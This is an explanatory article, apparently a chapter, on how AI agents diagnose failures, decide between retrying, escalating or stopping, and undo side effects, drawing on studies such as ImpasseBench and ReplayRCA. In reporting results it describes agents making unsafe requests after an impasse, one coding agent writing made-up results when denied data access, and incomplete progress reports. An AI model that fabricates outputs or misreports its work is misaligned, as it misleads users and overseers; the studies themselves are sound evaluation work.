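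Recognising problems helped when time or money was short, and Kondrakunta and colleagues accept that an agent with unlimited resources wouldn't need to recognise them. They also hand-wrote the patterns that define a problem, including how strong an objection must be before it could lead to a strike. The agent treats any discrepancy that fits no pattern as harmless, so it would ignore a new kind of threat.

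### Diagnosis as a search for false assumptions

The failed order does threaten the agent's goal, so the agent needs a diagnosis. It predicted that the order would succeed because it made several assumptions, at least one of which must be false. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, worked out how to find the faulty parts of a machine. The same method works for finding the false assumptions behind a plan.

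A *conflict* is a set of assumptions that cannot all be true, given what the agent has observed. A *diagnosis* is a set of assumptions that contains at least one member of every conflict and has no unnecessary members. If the agent gives up the assumptions in a diagnosis, everything else it believes fits the observations again.

Suppose the agent has looked at the list of orders and found that the order doesn't exist, so the error message was true. Its prediction rested on five assumptions:

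- The server was working.
- The saved card is valid.
- The code passes the right card identifier.
- The ordering call still works as it did before.
- The user has enough money.

These five assumptions form a conflict, and so far each is a diagnosis by itself. To narrow them down, the agent asks the shop to verify the user's backup card, using a call that charges nothing and finds the identifier with the same code. This call also fails, and it doesn't depend on the saved card, the ordering call or the user's money. The new conflict therefore contains only three assumptions: the server was working, the code passes the right identifier, and the backup card is valid.

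Either a faulty server or faulty code would explain both failures. Otherwise, the backup card must be invalid and one of the assumptions about the saved card, the ordering call or the money must be wrong. That gives five diagnoses, two with a single fault and three with a pair. The server and the code could both be faulty, but that combination doesn't count as a diagnosis because either fault alone explains both failures.

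The method uses no probabilities, so the agent has to rank the diagnoses in a separate step. If each assumption has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, a particular single fault is 19 times as probable as a particular pair. But the faults may not be independent. If both cards come from the same bank and expired in the same month, the pair could be the best explanation.

A longer list of assumptions makes the search slow, since 30 assumptions have more than a billion subsets. *DynamicHS* (2020), a paper on speeding up the search, points out that checking whether even one set of assumptions fits the observations is often NP-complete or harder, which means no known method is always fast. Good diagnosis programs therefore try to compute as few conflicts as possible.

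### Inferring an unseen event

An event the agent didn't see can also surprise it, even when it is right about its own actions. *Explanation-based Goal Monitors for Autonomous Agents* (Dannenhauer, Molineaux and Cox, 2019) gives an example from the video game Minecraft. An agent on its way to chop wood notices that its health has dropped. A program called DiscoverHistory looks for events that would explain the drop and finds two possibilities. A skeleton archer nearby may have shot the agent, or the agent may have set off a hidden arrow trap.

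The agent forms a goal for each explanation and starts with the goal it ranks first, while watching for evidence about both explanations. If it sees a skeleton, it switches to dealing with the skeleton. If it learns that there is no skeleton, it drops that goal and turns to the trap.

DiscoverHistory can only explain a surprise using events already in the agent's model. *Learning Unknown Event Models* (Molineaux and Aha, 2014) extends it to surprises that those events can't explain. The paper's agent, FoolMeTwice, builds on ARTUE, the early goal-driven agent.

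FoolMeTwice first works out when the unknown event happened. It searches for the history with the lowest total penalty that fits its observations. Adding a known event or changing an assumption about the starting state adds a penalty of 1, while filling a gap with an invented event whose only effect is the surprising fact adds 10. The agent therefore uses an invented event only when familiar explanations fail or become too complicated.

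It then looks for the conditions that trigger the event. For each surprise, it collects the states in which the event could have happened, and assumes that the event did not happen in any other state. It searches for a condition that is true in at least one of the collected states for every surprise and in none of the other states. Suppose that every failed order in the shop went to a newly created address and every successful order went to an old one. The agent could infer that new addresses trigger a refusal. If the failed orders had also all used the same card, it could not tell which condition mattered.

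Finally, the agent adds the learned event to its model and uses it in planning. If the same fact surprises the agent again, it discards the event and learns a new version from all the evidence. It can also abandon a learned event that leads to false predictions.

Molineaux and Aha tested this in two simulated worlds, each with one event missing from the agent's model. In one, a satellite's lens broke when the satellite photographed an object that was too bright. In the other, a robot slowed to half speed in mud that it couldn't see, although it received a signal when it was next to a muddy square. After five training scenarios, the agent had made more than 90% of the improvement that a complete model would have given it.

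Both worlds were deterministic, so the same conditions always triggered the event. The method cannot learn conditions that involve numbers, such as a spending limit. The agent also takes a failed search for an explanation to mean that its model is missing an event. If the search fails because it runs out of computing time, the agent may invent an event that never happened. It may also find a familiar explanation that is wrong and miss the chance to learn.

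### A cause the agent has no variable for

An agent can learn that new addresses trigger a refusal only if it already records whether an address is new. Otherwise, it can't find that condition by searching its records.

*Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that grows barley. It has learned which seed and fertiliser to use, but one year the crop is deformed. The cause is a fungus that spreads in hot weather, and the remedy is fungicide. The agent has no variable for fungus and no action for applying fungicide, and it's unlikely to discover either by planting more barley.

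The agent can, however, discover that it is missing a variable. In their model, the reward depends only on the state of the world, so if two trials match on every variable the agent knows about but give different rewards, there must be another variable. Contradictory advice can also reveal this. If an expert recommends fertiliser over pesticide in one season and the reverse in another, and the two seasons look identical to the agent, it infers that they differed in some way it can't see.

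The agent then asks the expert what was different. Innes and colleagues don't let it guess, because it might later have to withdraw a guessed variable or work out that the variable was the same as one it had since learned about. The number of possible causal structures also grows extremely fast with the number of variables, so the expert introduces at most one new variable per message.

They tested the agent on 10 randomly generated problems, each with 21 yes-or-no variables. It started with only two of the variables and learned from 3,000 trials and messages. The table gives the average reward lost per decision compared with the best possible policy, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 50.

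| Agent | Most favourable problem | Least favourable problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores evidence that a variable is missing | 1.85 | 3.05 |
| Adds variables, but resets its probabilities each time | 0.78 | 1.44 |
| Adds variables and carries its probabilities over | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Knows all the variables from the start | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Carrying over what the agent had learned roughly halved the loss on the first problem. An expert who corrected the agent much more readily didn't improve the result. Each message took the place of a trial, so the agent had less experience to learn from.

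These results depend on an expert who knows the whole problem, never makes a mistake and always answers. They also depend on rewards without noise. If identical situations can produce different rewards by chance, two mismatched trials are not enough to show that a variable is missing, and the agent would need a statistical test.

Innes and Lascarides (2019) point out in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* that a missing variable can also break the Markov assumption in tasks with many steps. Suppose a shop locks an account after three failed payments, and the agent has no variable for a locked account. The fourth attempt fails even with a valid card, although the agent sees the same state as when a valid card worked. The outcome therefore seems to depend on the number of earlier attempts as well as the current state.

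### A retry as an experiment

An overloaded server may have recovered by the time the agent looks for a cause. The agent can investigate by repeating the call, provided it knows that the first attempt had no effect. If the retry succeeds, the fault was temporary. If it fails, a lasting fault becomes more likely, and the agent can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much more likely.

Suppose that, from past failures, the agent puts the probability of a transient fault at 0.7 and of a persistent one at 0.3. If the fault is transient, a retry fails with probability 0.2. If it is persistent, a retry always fails. After one failed retry,

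P(persistent) = (0.3 × 1.0) / (0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.30 / 0.44 ≈ 0.68

After a second failure, 0.2 becomes 0.2² = 0.04, which gives 0.30 / 0.328 ≈ 0.91. Another retry is therefore less likely to work.

| Failed retries so far | Probability of a persistent fault | Chance that the next retry succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

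Whether a 7% chance justifies another attempt depends on what the attempt costs and what else the agent could do.

The calculation treats the retries as independent, which is wrong if the agent makes them too close together. An overload that lasts a minute will still be there a second later. If a transient fault makes an immediate retry fail with probability 0.9 instead of 0.2, one failed retry raises the probability of a persistent fault only from 0.30 to 0.32, so the agent learns more if it waits before retrying.

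An identical retry also can't distinguish between persistent causes, because it fails whether the card has expired, the code passes the wrong identifier or the shop has added a confirmation step. To tell these apart, the agent has to change one thing and keep the rest the same, as it did when it checked the backup card.

### Replaying a failed run with one action changed

When a language-model agent fails after dozens of steps, many actions in its record could be to blame. Researchers often ask another language model to find the decisive mistake, then compare its answer with a person's label. But the label is a judgement, and more than one answer may be good. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) instead tests whether changing the suspected action would have led to success.

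In their method, a language model acts as the diagnoser. It reads the whole record of a failed run and knows that the run failed, but not why. It names one step and one replacement action. Software then tests the answer as follows:

1. It restores the state before the chosen step by repeating every earlier action from the start, and checks that each result matches the record exactly.
2. It carries out the replacement action in place of the original one.
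3. The agent that failed sees the result and continues without help until it finishes or runs out of steps. The software repeats this five times, because the agent's choices vary.
4. As a placebo, the software restores the same state, carries out the agent's original action, and again lets the agent continue five times.

The score, called *causal repair*, is the success rate with the replacement action minus the success rate with the original. If the agent succeeds five times out of five with the replacement and once out of five with the original, the score is 100 − 20 = 80 percentage points.

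The placebo matters because an agent that gets a second chance may succeed without any correction. When Canale and Soulis replayed the original action at randomly chosen steps, the agents went on to succeed 27.7% of the time. Without the placebo, those successes could have been attributed to the diagnoser. The software also removes or shortens free text in the replacement action so that the diagnoser can't use it to give the agent instructions.

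The failures came from small language models doing office work for a simulated online retailer. In one task, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, which involved finding the current policy, deducting earlier refunds and reading a memo about a strike. Canale and Soulis kept 62 failures in which the agent also failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task. These runs averaged 66 steps.

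Thirteen models diagnosed all 62 failures. Their causal repair scores ranged from 32.3 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 51.3 for Grok 4.7, so even the best score amounts to repairing about half the failures. The ranking is unreliable because no difference between any two models remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, and because the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting, at which Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 47.4. There were five failures that no model repaired, and some failures combine several independent mistakes that a single action can't undo.

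In one 44-step run, the agent didn't send the customer a complete email. Nine of the models replaced the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five continuations out of five, compared with one for the placebo. Three models went back to step 34 and had the agent look up an order, which worked one to three times out of five, compared with none for the placebo. But a confident diagnosis can make things worse than leaving the agent alone. When Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the amount of a refund at step 42, the agent failed every time, although it had succeeded three times out of five with its original refund.

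### How far to trust a stated diagnosis

Agreement among models is some evidence that a diagnosis is useful. When a model chose the step that the other models most often chose, its repair score averaged 48.1 points, compared with 30.5 when it chose a different step. But GPT-6 Astra, which picked the most popular step more often than any other model (in 87% of cases), came eighth for causal repair. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between agreement and causal repair was only 0.43.

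A shortcut can also score well against the labels. Canale and Soulis cite Naagarajan and Streif's finding that always blaming the last step gives the labelled answer 67 to 96% of the time in existing tests. In *ReplayRCA*, forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to choose the last step reduced its score from 45.2 to 28.1.

However, a successful repair doesn't prove that the diagnoser found the original cause. Suppose an agent doesn't read the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Making it read the policy or correcting the amount could each repair the run, but only the first addresses why the agent went wrong. The score also doesn't cover the diagnoser's written explanation, so a model could score well by choosing an effective action even if it gave a false reason for it.

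Diagnosis can be harder during a run than after it. In a second test, Canale and Soulis had five models watch the runs and gave each model one chance to replace an irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, before it happened. The models didn't know which runs would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol's repair score on the failing runs was 30.6 points, down from 45.2 when it diagnosed them afterwards. It tended to step in early and have the agent read something, so the agent could still make the same mistake later. The three other models that took both tests showed no clear difference.

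All of this comes from one simulated workplace, and 41 of the 62 failures came from a single agent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The figures may be quite different for stronger agents or other kinds of work.

Still, they are a reason to be sceptical when an agent explains its own error. The explanation is more text the model produces from the record of the run. Unless the agent has tried an alternative, it has no evidence of what acting differently would have done, and the outside models lacked that evidence too. Their answers were also unstable. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same failures twice, it chose the same step only 74% of the time.

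An agent explaining its own run probably has a further handicap, because whatever misled it the first time may mislead it again. In 17 of the 33 failures where some of the information was in images, the agent never opened an attachment. If it didn't realise that the attachments mattered, it is unlikely to identify its failure to open them as the cause. The main results in *ReplayRCA* don't separate cases where a model diagnosed its own run, so they don't measure the size of this handicap. The handicap matters most when an agent stores its explanation as a lesson for later tasks.

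An agent can test such an explanation by replaying what happened, but only in a simulation or a copy of the system, since it can't rewind a real shop. In a real shop, it can still look for a safe test whose result depends on whether the explanation is right. If it blames the failed order on the wrong card identifier, it can correct the identifier and repeat the call that verifies a card without charging it. If that call still fails, the wrong identifier can't be the whole explanation.

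## Choosing between retrying, replanning, asking for help and stopping

If the card verifies after the agent corrects the identifier, the agent should make the same correction in the ordering call. Other diagnoses need different responses. Since any diagnosis may be wrong, the agent also needs to know what would show that it chose the wrong response.

| Response | Diagnosis that supports it | Sign that it was the wrong choice |
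|---|---|---|
| Retry the same action | The fault is temporary and repeating the action is safe | The same error returns after a wait |
| Refresh the observation | The agent's facts may be out of date | The new facts match the old ones |
| Repair the step | The action itself contains a mistake | The corrected action fails in the same way |
| Replan | This step can't work, but another route to the goal exists | The new plan fails because of the same obstacle |
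| Change the goal | No plan reaches the goal, but another goal would serve the same purpose | The user rejects the substitute |
| Escalate | Only someone else can remove the obstacle | The person makes a change that the agent could have made itself |
| Stop | The goal is already met or impossible, or further action would do harm | The task turns out to be unfinished but possible |

Refreshing usually takes little effort and rarely does harm, so it is a sensible first step when the agent can't tell the possible causes apart. Because it often leads straight to a new plan, it takes paired runs from the same state to tell whether the new facts or the new plan helped. Changing the goal needs more care. If no card can cover the price of the lamp, the agent may treat a cheaper lamp as a good substitute when the user wanted that particular one.

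### When another retry is worth its cost

Suppose that placing the order is worth 10. Handing the problem to the user is worth 6, because the user can still get the lamp but has to spend time on it. Each retry costs 0.5. If the next retry succeeds with probability p, and the agent hands off if it fails, the expected value of retrying is

10p + 6(1 − p) − 0.5

Handing off immediately is worth 6, so a retry is worthwhile only if 4p exceeds 0.5, or p exceeds 0.125. By Bayes' rule, the chance of success was 0.56 for the first retry, 0.25 for the second and 0.07 for the third. The agent should therefore retry twice and then hand off.

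This plan is worth about 8.0 on average. A third retry would lose about 0.2 on average, and later retries can't make up for it because they are even less likely to succeed. An agent that retried up to 80 times and never handed off would average −5.4. In the 30% of cases where the fault is persistent, all 80 retries would fail and the agent would lose 40.

The threshold is the penalty for a retry divided by the difference between the value of finishing and the value of the best alternative. The agent would retry once if handing off were worth 9, which gives a threshold of 0.5, and three times if handing off were worth nothing, which gives 0.05. The best alternative can also be another way to finish the task. If the user has a second valid card, the agent should switch to it sooner than it would give up if it had no other card to try. The penalty also has to include possible damage, such as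 a duplicate order.

A real agent seldom knows these values precisely. But many language-model agents continue for so long that no plausible values would justify it.

### How long agents continue at an impasse

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents stop when they can't make progress. Its benchmark, ImpasseBench, starts with 102 bug-repair tasks from ten Python projects. An agent could solve each task in a normal environment, but the experimenters then introduced one of twelve blockers.

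| Type of blocker | The blockers | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent barrier | Read-only file system; no space to write; source code the agent can't read; source code it can't change; missing software package; early loss of the sandbox | Check for a way round, then report what help is needed |
| Limit on testing | Tests the agent can't read; damaged Python installation; loss of the sandbox after an edit | Save the repair and report that it is untested |
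| Temporary fault | One failed call to the version-control program; two failed calls to the sandbox | Retry and continue |
| Mismatched task | The bug is already gone | Check, then report this |

An agent fails tasks with temporary faults if it gives up at the first error, and tasks with persistent barriers if it never gives up.

To judge whether an agent continued for too long, the experimenters marked when it had seen enough evidence of the problem. For each blocker, they wrote a card, hidden from the agent, listing the errors, diagnostic facts and failed recovery attempts that together establish the problem. Ordinary code compares the agent's commands and their results with the card. The *point of sufficient evidence* is the first step by which all the required evidence has appeared.

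For example, when the agent can't change the source code, it must have had an edit refused and also have either seen that another account owns the file or tried and failed to change the permissions. For a missing package, the agent must have tried and failed to install the package. For a permanent loss of the sandbox, it must have seen three calls fail in a row, because the temporary fault produces the same error twice and then clears.

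Each agent had 80 steps, which was plenty for normal work, since 98.5% of runs with either no blocker or a temporary fault ended without reaching a limit. Eight models attempted the tasks with and without a special escalation tool, producing 19,371 recorded runs, or *trajectories*. Agents without the tool could still stop honestly by using the ordinary submission tool to mark a repair as unverified and explain why.

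Without the escalation tool, agents gathered enough evidence that only outside help could restore progress in 98.6% of runs with persistent barriers, after 7.5 steps on average. They then made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and 33.5% of runs exhausted the budget. Continuing to try after gathering this evidence is called *over-persistence*. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had enough evidence at step 13 and made 67 more calls before it ran out of steps. With the escalation tool on the same task, it had enough evidence at step 12 but didn't escalate until step 43.

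The models differed greatly on persistent barriers:

| Model | Bugs fixed with no blocker | Calls after sufficient evidence | Budget exhausted, no escalation tool | Budget exhausted, with the tool | Escalated, with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6% | 11.1 | 0% | 0% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.6% | 10.5 | 0% | 0% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.6% | 56.2 | 40.5% | 0.5% | 93.7% |
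| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 59.5 | 48.8% | 12.2% | 82.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.8% | 66.0 | 90.4% | 25.8% | 68.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.9% | 67.9 | 87.1% | 13.8% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51.0% | 21.9 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 43.1% | 14.6 | 0.6% | 0% | 19.7% |

A model's ability to fix bugs doesn't explain whether it stops before running out of steps. The two models best at fixing bugs and the two worst almost never ran out, while the four in between often did. Chen and colleagues attribute over-persistence to training that rewards agents for completing tasks. This is plausible, but they didn't compare models with different training.

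An agent may still be able to make progress after the point of sufficient evidence, so some of its later calls may be reasonable. The clearest case is a missing package. In a follow-up on different tasks, Qwen3-Coder 30B repaired at least 46 of 100 bugs despite a missing package and never escalated. Missing packages account for only about 6% of the runs with persistent barriers in the main study, so they have little effect on the overall figures.

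The experimenters also counted unsafe requests, whether or not they succeeded. Without the escalation tool, 3.8% of runs with persistent barriers contained at least one. The rate was 18.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, no more than 4.2% for any other model, and zero for both Qwen models. All of these requests came after the point of sufficient evidence, but so does most of a long run, because that point comes at step 7 or 8. The same agents made no detected unsafe requests when there was no barrier or only a temporary fault, which is stronger evidence that the persistent barriers prompted the requests.

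### Making it easier to hand off

The escalation tool ended the run and filed a report, and agents were instructed to use it for persistent problems they couldn't fix from inside the sandbox. With both the tool and the instruction in place, the share of runs that exhausted the budget on persistent barriers fell from 33.5% to 6.6%. The average number of calls agents made after they had sufficient evidence fell from 38.9 to 17.5, and the share of runs with an unsafe request after that point fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. Agents gathered the evidence no sooner than before, but they acted on it differently. The study can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the instruction. Shorter runs also leave less time for unsafe requests, so the agents may not have become more careful at each step.

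The tool made little difference on tasks where the bug was already gone. Agents checked the behaviour, left the code alone and reported the mismatch in 10.7% of those runs without the tool and 11.5% with it. These agents had met no obstacle that would prompt them to ask for help.

Making it easier for an agent to hand off a task can also lead it to give up too soon. In the 816 runs where the sandbox failed twice and then recovered, agents with the tool escalated ten times and submitted no repair in any of those ten runs. Nine of the escalations came from GPT-5.6 Terra, which was among the best at stopping when a barrier was persistent. With the tool, Terra's repair rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, although a difference of that size could be due to chance.

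All ten premature handoffs happened in runs where the file editor was the first tool to fail. Terra escalated in nine of its 15 runs of this kind, and in none of the 87 where a shell command failed first. Terra and Kimi together had 24 runs where the editor failed first. They carried on in 14 of them and produced a repair each time, and eight of the repairs passed the tests. Ten of those 14 runs used only shell commands after the failure, so the agent could have changed the file that way instead of retrying the editor or handing off.

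Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely used the escalation tool, so the team added a monitor to its harness. The monitor followed fixed rules and had access only to the information available to the agent. For a permission problem, it waited for a denied read or write, evidence of who owned the file, and a refused attempt to change the permissions. It then reminded the agent of these facts, prompted it to consider what work was still possible, and provided a partly completed report. The agent decided what to do. If it escalated, a script removed the blocker and the agent continued with its remaining steps.

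On 102 new tasks with five persistent barriers each, the monitor raised escalations from 16.3% to 42.5% of runs, and successful repairs from 7.6% to 21.8%. Most of the gain came in runs where the agent couldn't read or change the source code. When it couldn't change the code, escalations rose from 4 to 79 and repairs from 2 to 43, out of 102. Results didn't improve when the agent lost the sandbox early. The monitor did not trigger in those runs because connection errors don't show whether an outage will last. More than half of the blocked runs still ended without an escalation.

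On tasks with no blocker, the agent fixed 50.3% of bugs without the monitor and 49.0% with it. The monitor sent no reminders in those runs, so its reminders can't have caused the difference. In another test, the harness itself repeated safe queries up to twice after certain errors, with short waits in between. This didn't significantly improve the repair rate for any of the six blockers tested. The agent had already recovered from the temporary sandbox fault every time without help.

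Escalation helps only if the person can act on the report. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, rated 74.1% of 3,149 reports from the main study sufficient for someone to take over. Almost all of them fully described the blocker, the help needed and when work could resume. But 35.7% gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress, including what it had changed and whether it had tested the changes. Without this information, a person may repeat work or trust an untested repair.

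The share of reports rated sufficient ranged from 52.7% for Kimi to 92.1% for Terra. Terra rated all the reports, including its own, without being told which model had written each one. The team didn't compare these ratings with human ones. The ratings also cover only whether a report included the needed information, so a complete report could still be false.

### Matching the help to the kind of failure

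Many agents can continue without a person if they get the right help. *Diagnosis Before Recovery* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this help should depend on what went wrong, since irrelevant material in the prompt can distract the agent. Designers often respond to every failure by adding more text, such as a reflection on the mistake, a longer manual or more examples.

Their method, called DARC, starts with a fixed library of interventions. It runs the agent on practice tasks, and a language model reads summaries of the failures and names the main kind. DARC then discards the interventions that don't address that kind of failure, and tries the rest on training tasks to measure how often each one succeeds and what it costs. Finally, it scores short sequences of interventions, where the agent moves to the next only if the last one failed:

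score = success rate − λ × max(0, average cost − free allowance)

λ sets how much each extra step lowers the score. Suppose that λ is 0.02, the first 20 steps carry no penalty, intervention A solves 60% of tasks in 10 steps, and B solves 80% in 30 steps. Together they solve 85%. If the agent tries A first, it needs B in 40% of cases, so it takes 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 22 steps on average and the score is 0.85 − 0.02 × 2 = 0.81. If it tries B first, it takes 32 steps on average and the score is 0.61. DARC picks the highest-scoring sequence and uses it for every later task of that type, so it diagnoses types of task rather than individual failures.

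Wang and colleagues used three types of task. In ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, agents often tried actions that weren't possible at that moment, so DARC ranked the possible actions and showed the agent only the top twelve. In AppWorld, agents didn't have the right sequence of calls, so DARC supplied procedures. In a financial task that required an exact format, DARC supplied one or two worked examples. The comparison below uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent.

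| Task | Matched help | Broad playbook | Mismatched help |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 91.9% | 52.2% | 52.2% |
| AppWorld | 70.2% | 61.9% | 64.9% |
| Finance | 94.5% | 80.5% | 37.8% |

With no help, the agent scored 40.1% in ALFWorld and 38.0% on the financial task, so the broad playbook did improve its scores. The differences in AppWorld are uncertain because the margins of error overlap. Matched help wasn't always best. Qwen3.5-27B completed 65.5% of AppWorld's harder tasks with DARC and 74.6% with a broad playbook.

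Another test in ALFWorld separated the shortlist of actions from the instructions that came with it. The figures are tasks solved out of 134.

| Actions shown to the agent | No recovery instructions | With recovery instructions |
|---|---|---|
| All possible actions | 53 | 52 |
| Top twelve | 58 | 119 |

Neither change did much alone. When the agent saw every action, the instructions led it to attempt impossible actions more often. Always taking the top-ranked action, without a language model, solved only about 40% of tasks. The combination worked because the right action was usually in the top twelve and the instructions helped the agent find it.

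These results support matching help to failures, but they are weaker evidence for the value of diagnosis. In another ALFWorld test, DARC solved 99.3% of tasks with diagnosis and 98.5% when it skipped diagnosis and searched the whole library, a difference that wasn't significant. Diagnosis reduced the number of sequences to search from 400 to 40, so it saves work when there are many possible interventions, but a full search can replace it if the agent can test them all.

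Both approaches depend on a reliable test of success. In the AppWorld runs, the benchmark's own checker determined whether an attempt had failed before the agent moved to the next intervention, but an agent in a real shop has no such checker. The accuracy of the diagnosis is also uncertain. The language model identified the right kind of failure in 97% of 72 practice runs, but each of the three kinds was typical of one benchmark, so the model may have needed only to recognise the benchmark.

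### How the delivery of an error message changes the next action

The same advice can also work or fail depending on where it appears in the conversation a language-model agent reads, which is divided into messages from the user, the model and its tools. *Same Error, Different Recovery* tested 13 open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, to see how delivering an error differently changed their next action.

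In the tests, the right action was to repeat the call after a temporary error, correct it after a fixable one, and stop and tell the user after an unrecoverable one. Some versions added a sentence telling the model which of these to do, so they test whether it follows a correct diagnosis but don't test whether it can diagnose the error itself.

Study 1 ran six models on 60 invented scenarios. It either left the error in the tool's message or removed the failed call and described the error in a note at the end of the user's request. Two of the models show the main patterns:

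| Delivery of the error | Qwen3-8B repeats after a temporary error | Qwen3-8B stops after an unrecoverable error | Llama-3.1-8B repeats after a temporary error | Llama-3.1-8B stops after an unrecoverable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool message | 0% | 100% | 98% | 2% |
| Tool message with guidance | 8% | 100% | 98% | 10% |
| Note in the user's request | 100% | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Note with guidance | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

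When the usual tool message reported an error, Qwen3-8B almost never repeated or corrected the call, even when it should have, while Llama-3.1-8B kept calling after almost every error. A model that responds in much the same way to every error can therefore seem good at retrying or at stopping. Qwen3-8B did retry when the error was moved into a note, but without guidance it also retried in 40% of the cases where it should have stopped. Across all six models, a note with guidance led to the right action after 99.9% of temporary and fixable errors, compared with 78.1% for a tool message with guidance.

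The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which never stopped when it had only the note. It made another call in all 60 scenarios even when the note was strengthened to forbid any further tool calls. When the failed call stayed in the conversation and a new user message followed it, the model stopped in 59 of 60 scenarios.

Study 2 therefore compared two ways of delivering the same note and guidance. One removed the failed call, as before, and the other kept it and put the note in a later user message. On new invented scenarios, keeping the call gave 3.9 percentage points more correct actions across seven smaller models and 5.3 points across six larger ones. Nearly all of the gain came from one Llama model in each group, and the other models did about equally well with either version. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors with the usual tool message, 2% with the failed call removed,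 and 100% with the call kept.

The researchers also inserted errors at 30 points in real coding sessions, with one model from each group. The smaller model acted correctly 55.6% of the time when the failed call was kept and 51.1% when it was removed. For the larger model, the figures were 57.8% and 45.6%. Only the larger model's difference was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant under stricter scoring that didn't accept a correct call made alongside other calls. For each model, the usual tool message scored 34.4 points below the version that kept the call, and also far below the version that removed it.

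In Study 3, software recognised each error and chose the guidance itself. This raised the pass rate for runs with visible errors on ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, by 14.2 points for the smaller models and 10.5 for the larger ones. It made no measurable difference on Kraishan's 24 tasks. The software gave the right guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's visible errors, the wrong guidance for 3.9%, and none for the rest. When the guidance was based on the true kind of each fault, the agent scored a further 17 to 19 points higher, even though the guidance was in the tool message, the less effective place for it. Correct diagnosis seems to have mattered more here than where the guidance was placed.

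Study 3 also included a coding agent that had to fetch data from a service that denied it access. With the notes, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without them, it reported the problem in seven and wrote a file of made-up results in five. This evidence is only suggestive because there were just six tasks and two models.

Putting a tool's error text in a user message is risky because an agent may then give more weight to instructions hidden in the error. The invented scenarios used tools that only read information, so a mistaken retry wasted a step but couldn't, for example, place a second order.

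## Carrying out a recovery without adding damage

An agent can diagnose a failure correctly and still cause harm while recovering from it. If the agent corrects the card identifier in the failed order and reruns the whole block, it repeats the first two calls, which had already added the lamp and created the address. The user then pays for two lamps and has two copies of the address. Running only the corrected third call avoids this.

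### Four ways to limit the damage

An action is *idempotent* if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting the number of lamps in the basket to one is idempotent, but adding one lamp isn't. A shop can also make orders safe to repeat by accepting an *idempotency key*, an identifier that the agent sends with its request. If the shop receives the same key again, it returns the original result instead of placing a second order.

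According to *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), this protection works only if the shop enforces the key and still has it on record when the retry arrives. The paper's simulated tools keep keys for 24 hours. The retry must also use the same key for the same operation with the same details. Adding a key to the retry doesn't help if the first request had none.

*Staging* means holding back effects until the whole task is ready to go ahead. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes local changes in a separate copy and queues outgoing actions, such as messages. If the task fails a final check, the system discards both. Staging doesn't work when the agent needs an action's real result before it can continue. For example, an agent negotiating a price can't learn how the seller will respond to an offer without sending it.

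*Rollback* restores a saved earlier state. It works for files and databases that the agent's own system controls. It can't recall an email or cancel an order in someone else's shop, so *Cordon* guarantees rollback only for local changes.

*Compensation* uses a new action to cancel the effect of an old one, such as deleting the extra address or refunding a charge. The idea comes from *sagas*, a database technique that splits a long job into small steps, each with its own undo action. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) apply it to agents in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*. Their software logs every tool call. If retries and alternative tools fail, it uses the log to undo the completed steps in reverse order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

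The software assumes that a tool with no known undo action has no side effects. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. The assumption is risky because sending an email, for example, has side effects but no undo action, so an agent should be careful about doing it.

Compensation can fail even when an undo action exists. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a €1,500 travel budget that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. The agent cancels the hotel when it finds it has overspent, but the flight is non-refundable. In another example, a supplier acts on an offer before the agent withdraws it. Compensation is also dangerous when the agent doesn't know whether the original action happened, because it might refund a payment that never went through. A refund tool that checks for the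 payment first avoids this.

These methods work best in combination. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that books refundable travel immediately and cancels it if the trip falls through, but holds the confirmation email until the bookings are final. In simulated retail tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and a 30% chance of a fault on each tool call, the system completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leaving unwanted or duplicate effects. Six alternatives did so on at most 7% of tasks, but a simpler method that went back to saved checkpoints did about as well as the full system, with 16 tasks.

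The difference showed up in a separate test of actions that can't be undone, where *Atomix* released all 500 valid emails and none of the 500 invalid ones. This relies on someone having correctly labelled each action as reversible or irreversible, and tools often lack such labels. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and found that 26% had none of the standard labels. Even a full set of labels gives only a hint that a call is safe to repeat. The labels can't specify how to undo a call or check whether it took effect, so an agent has to look for that in each tool's documentation.

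### When the reply is lost

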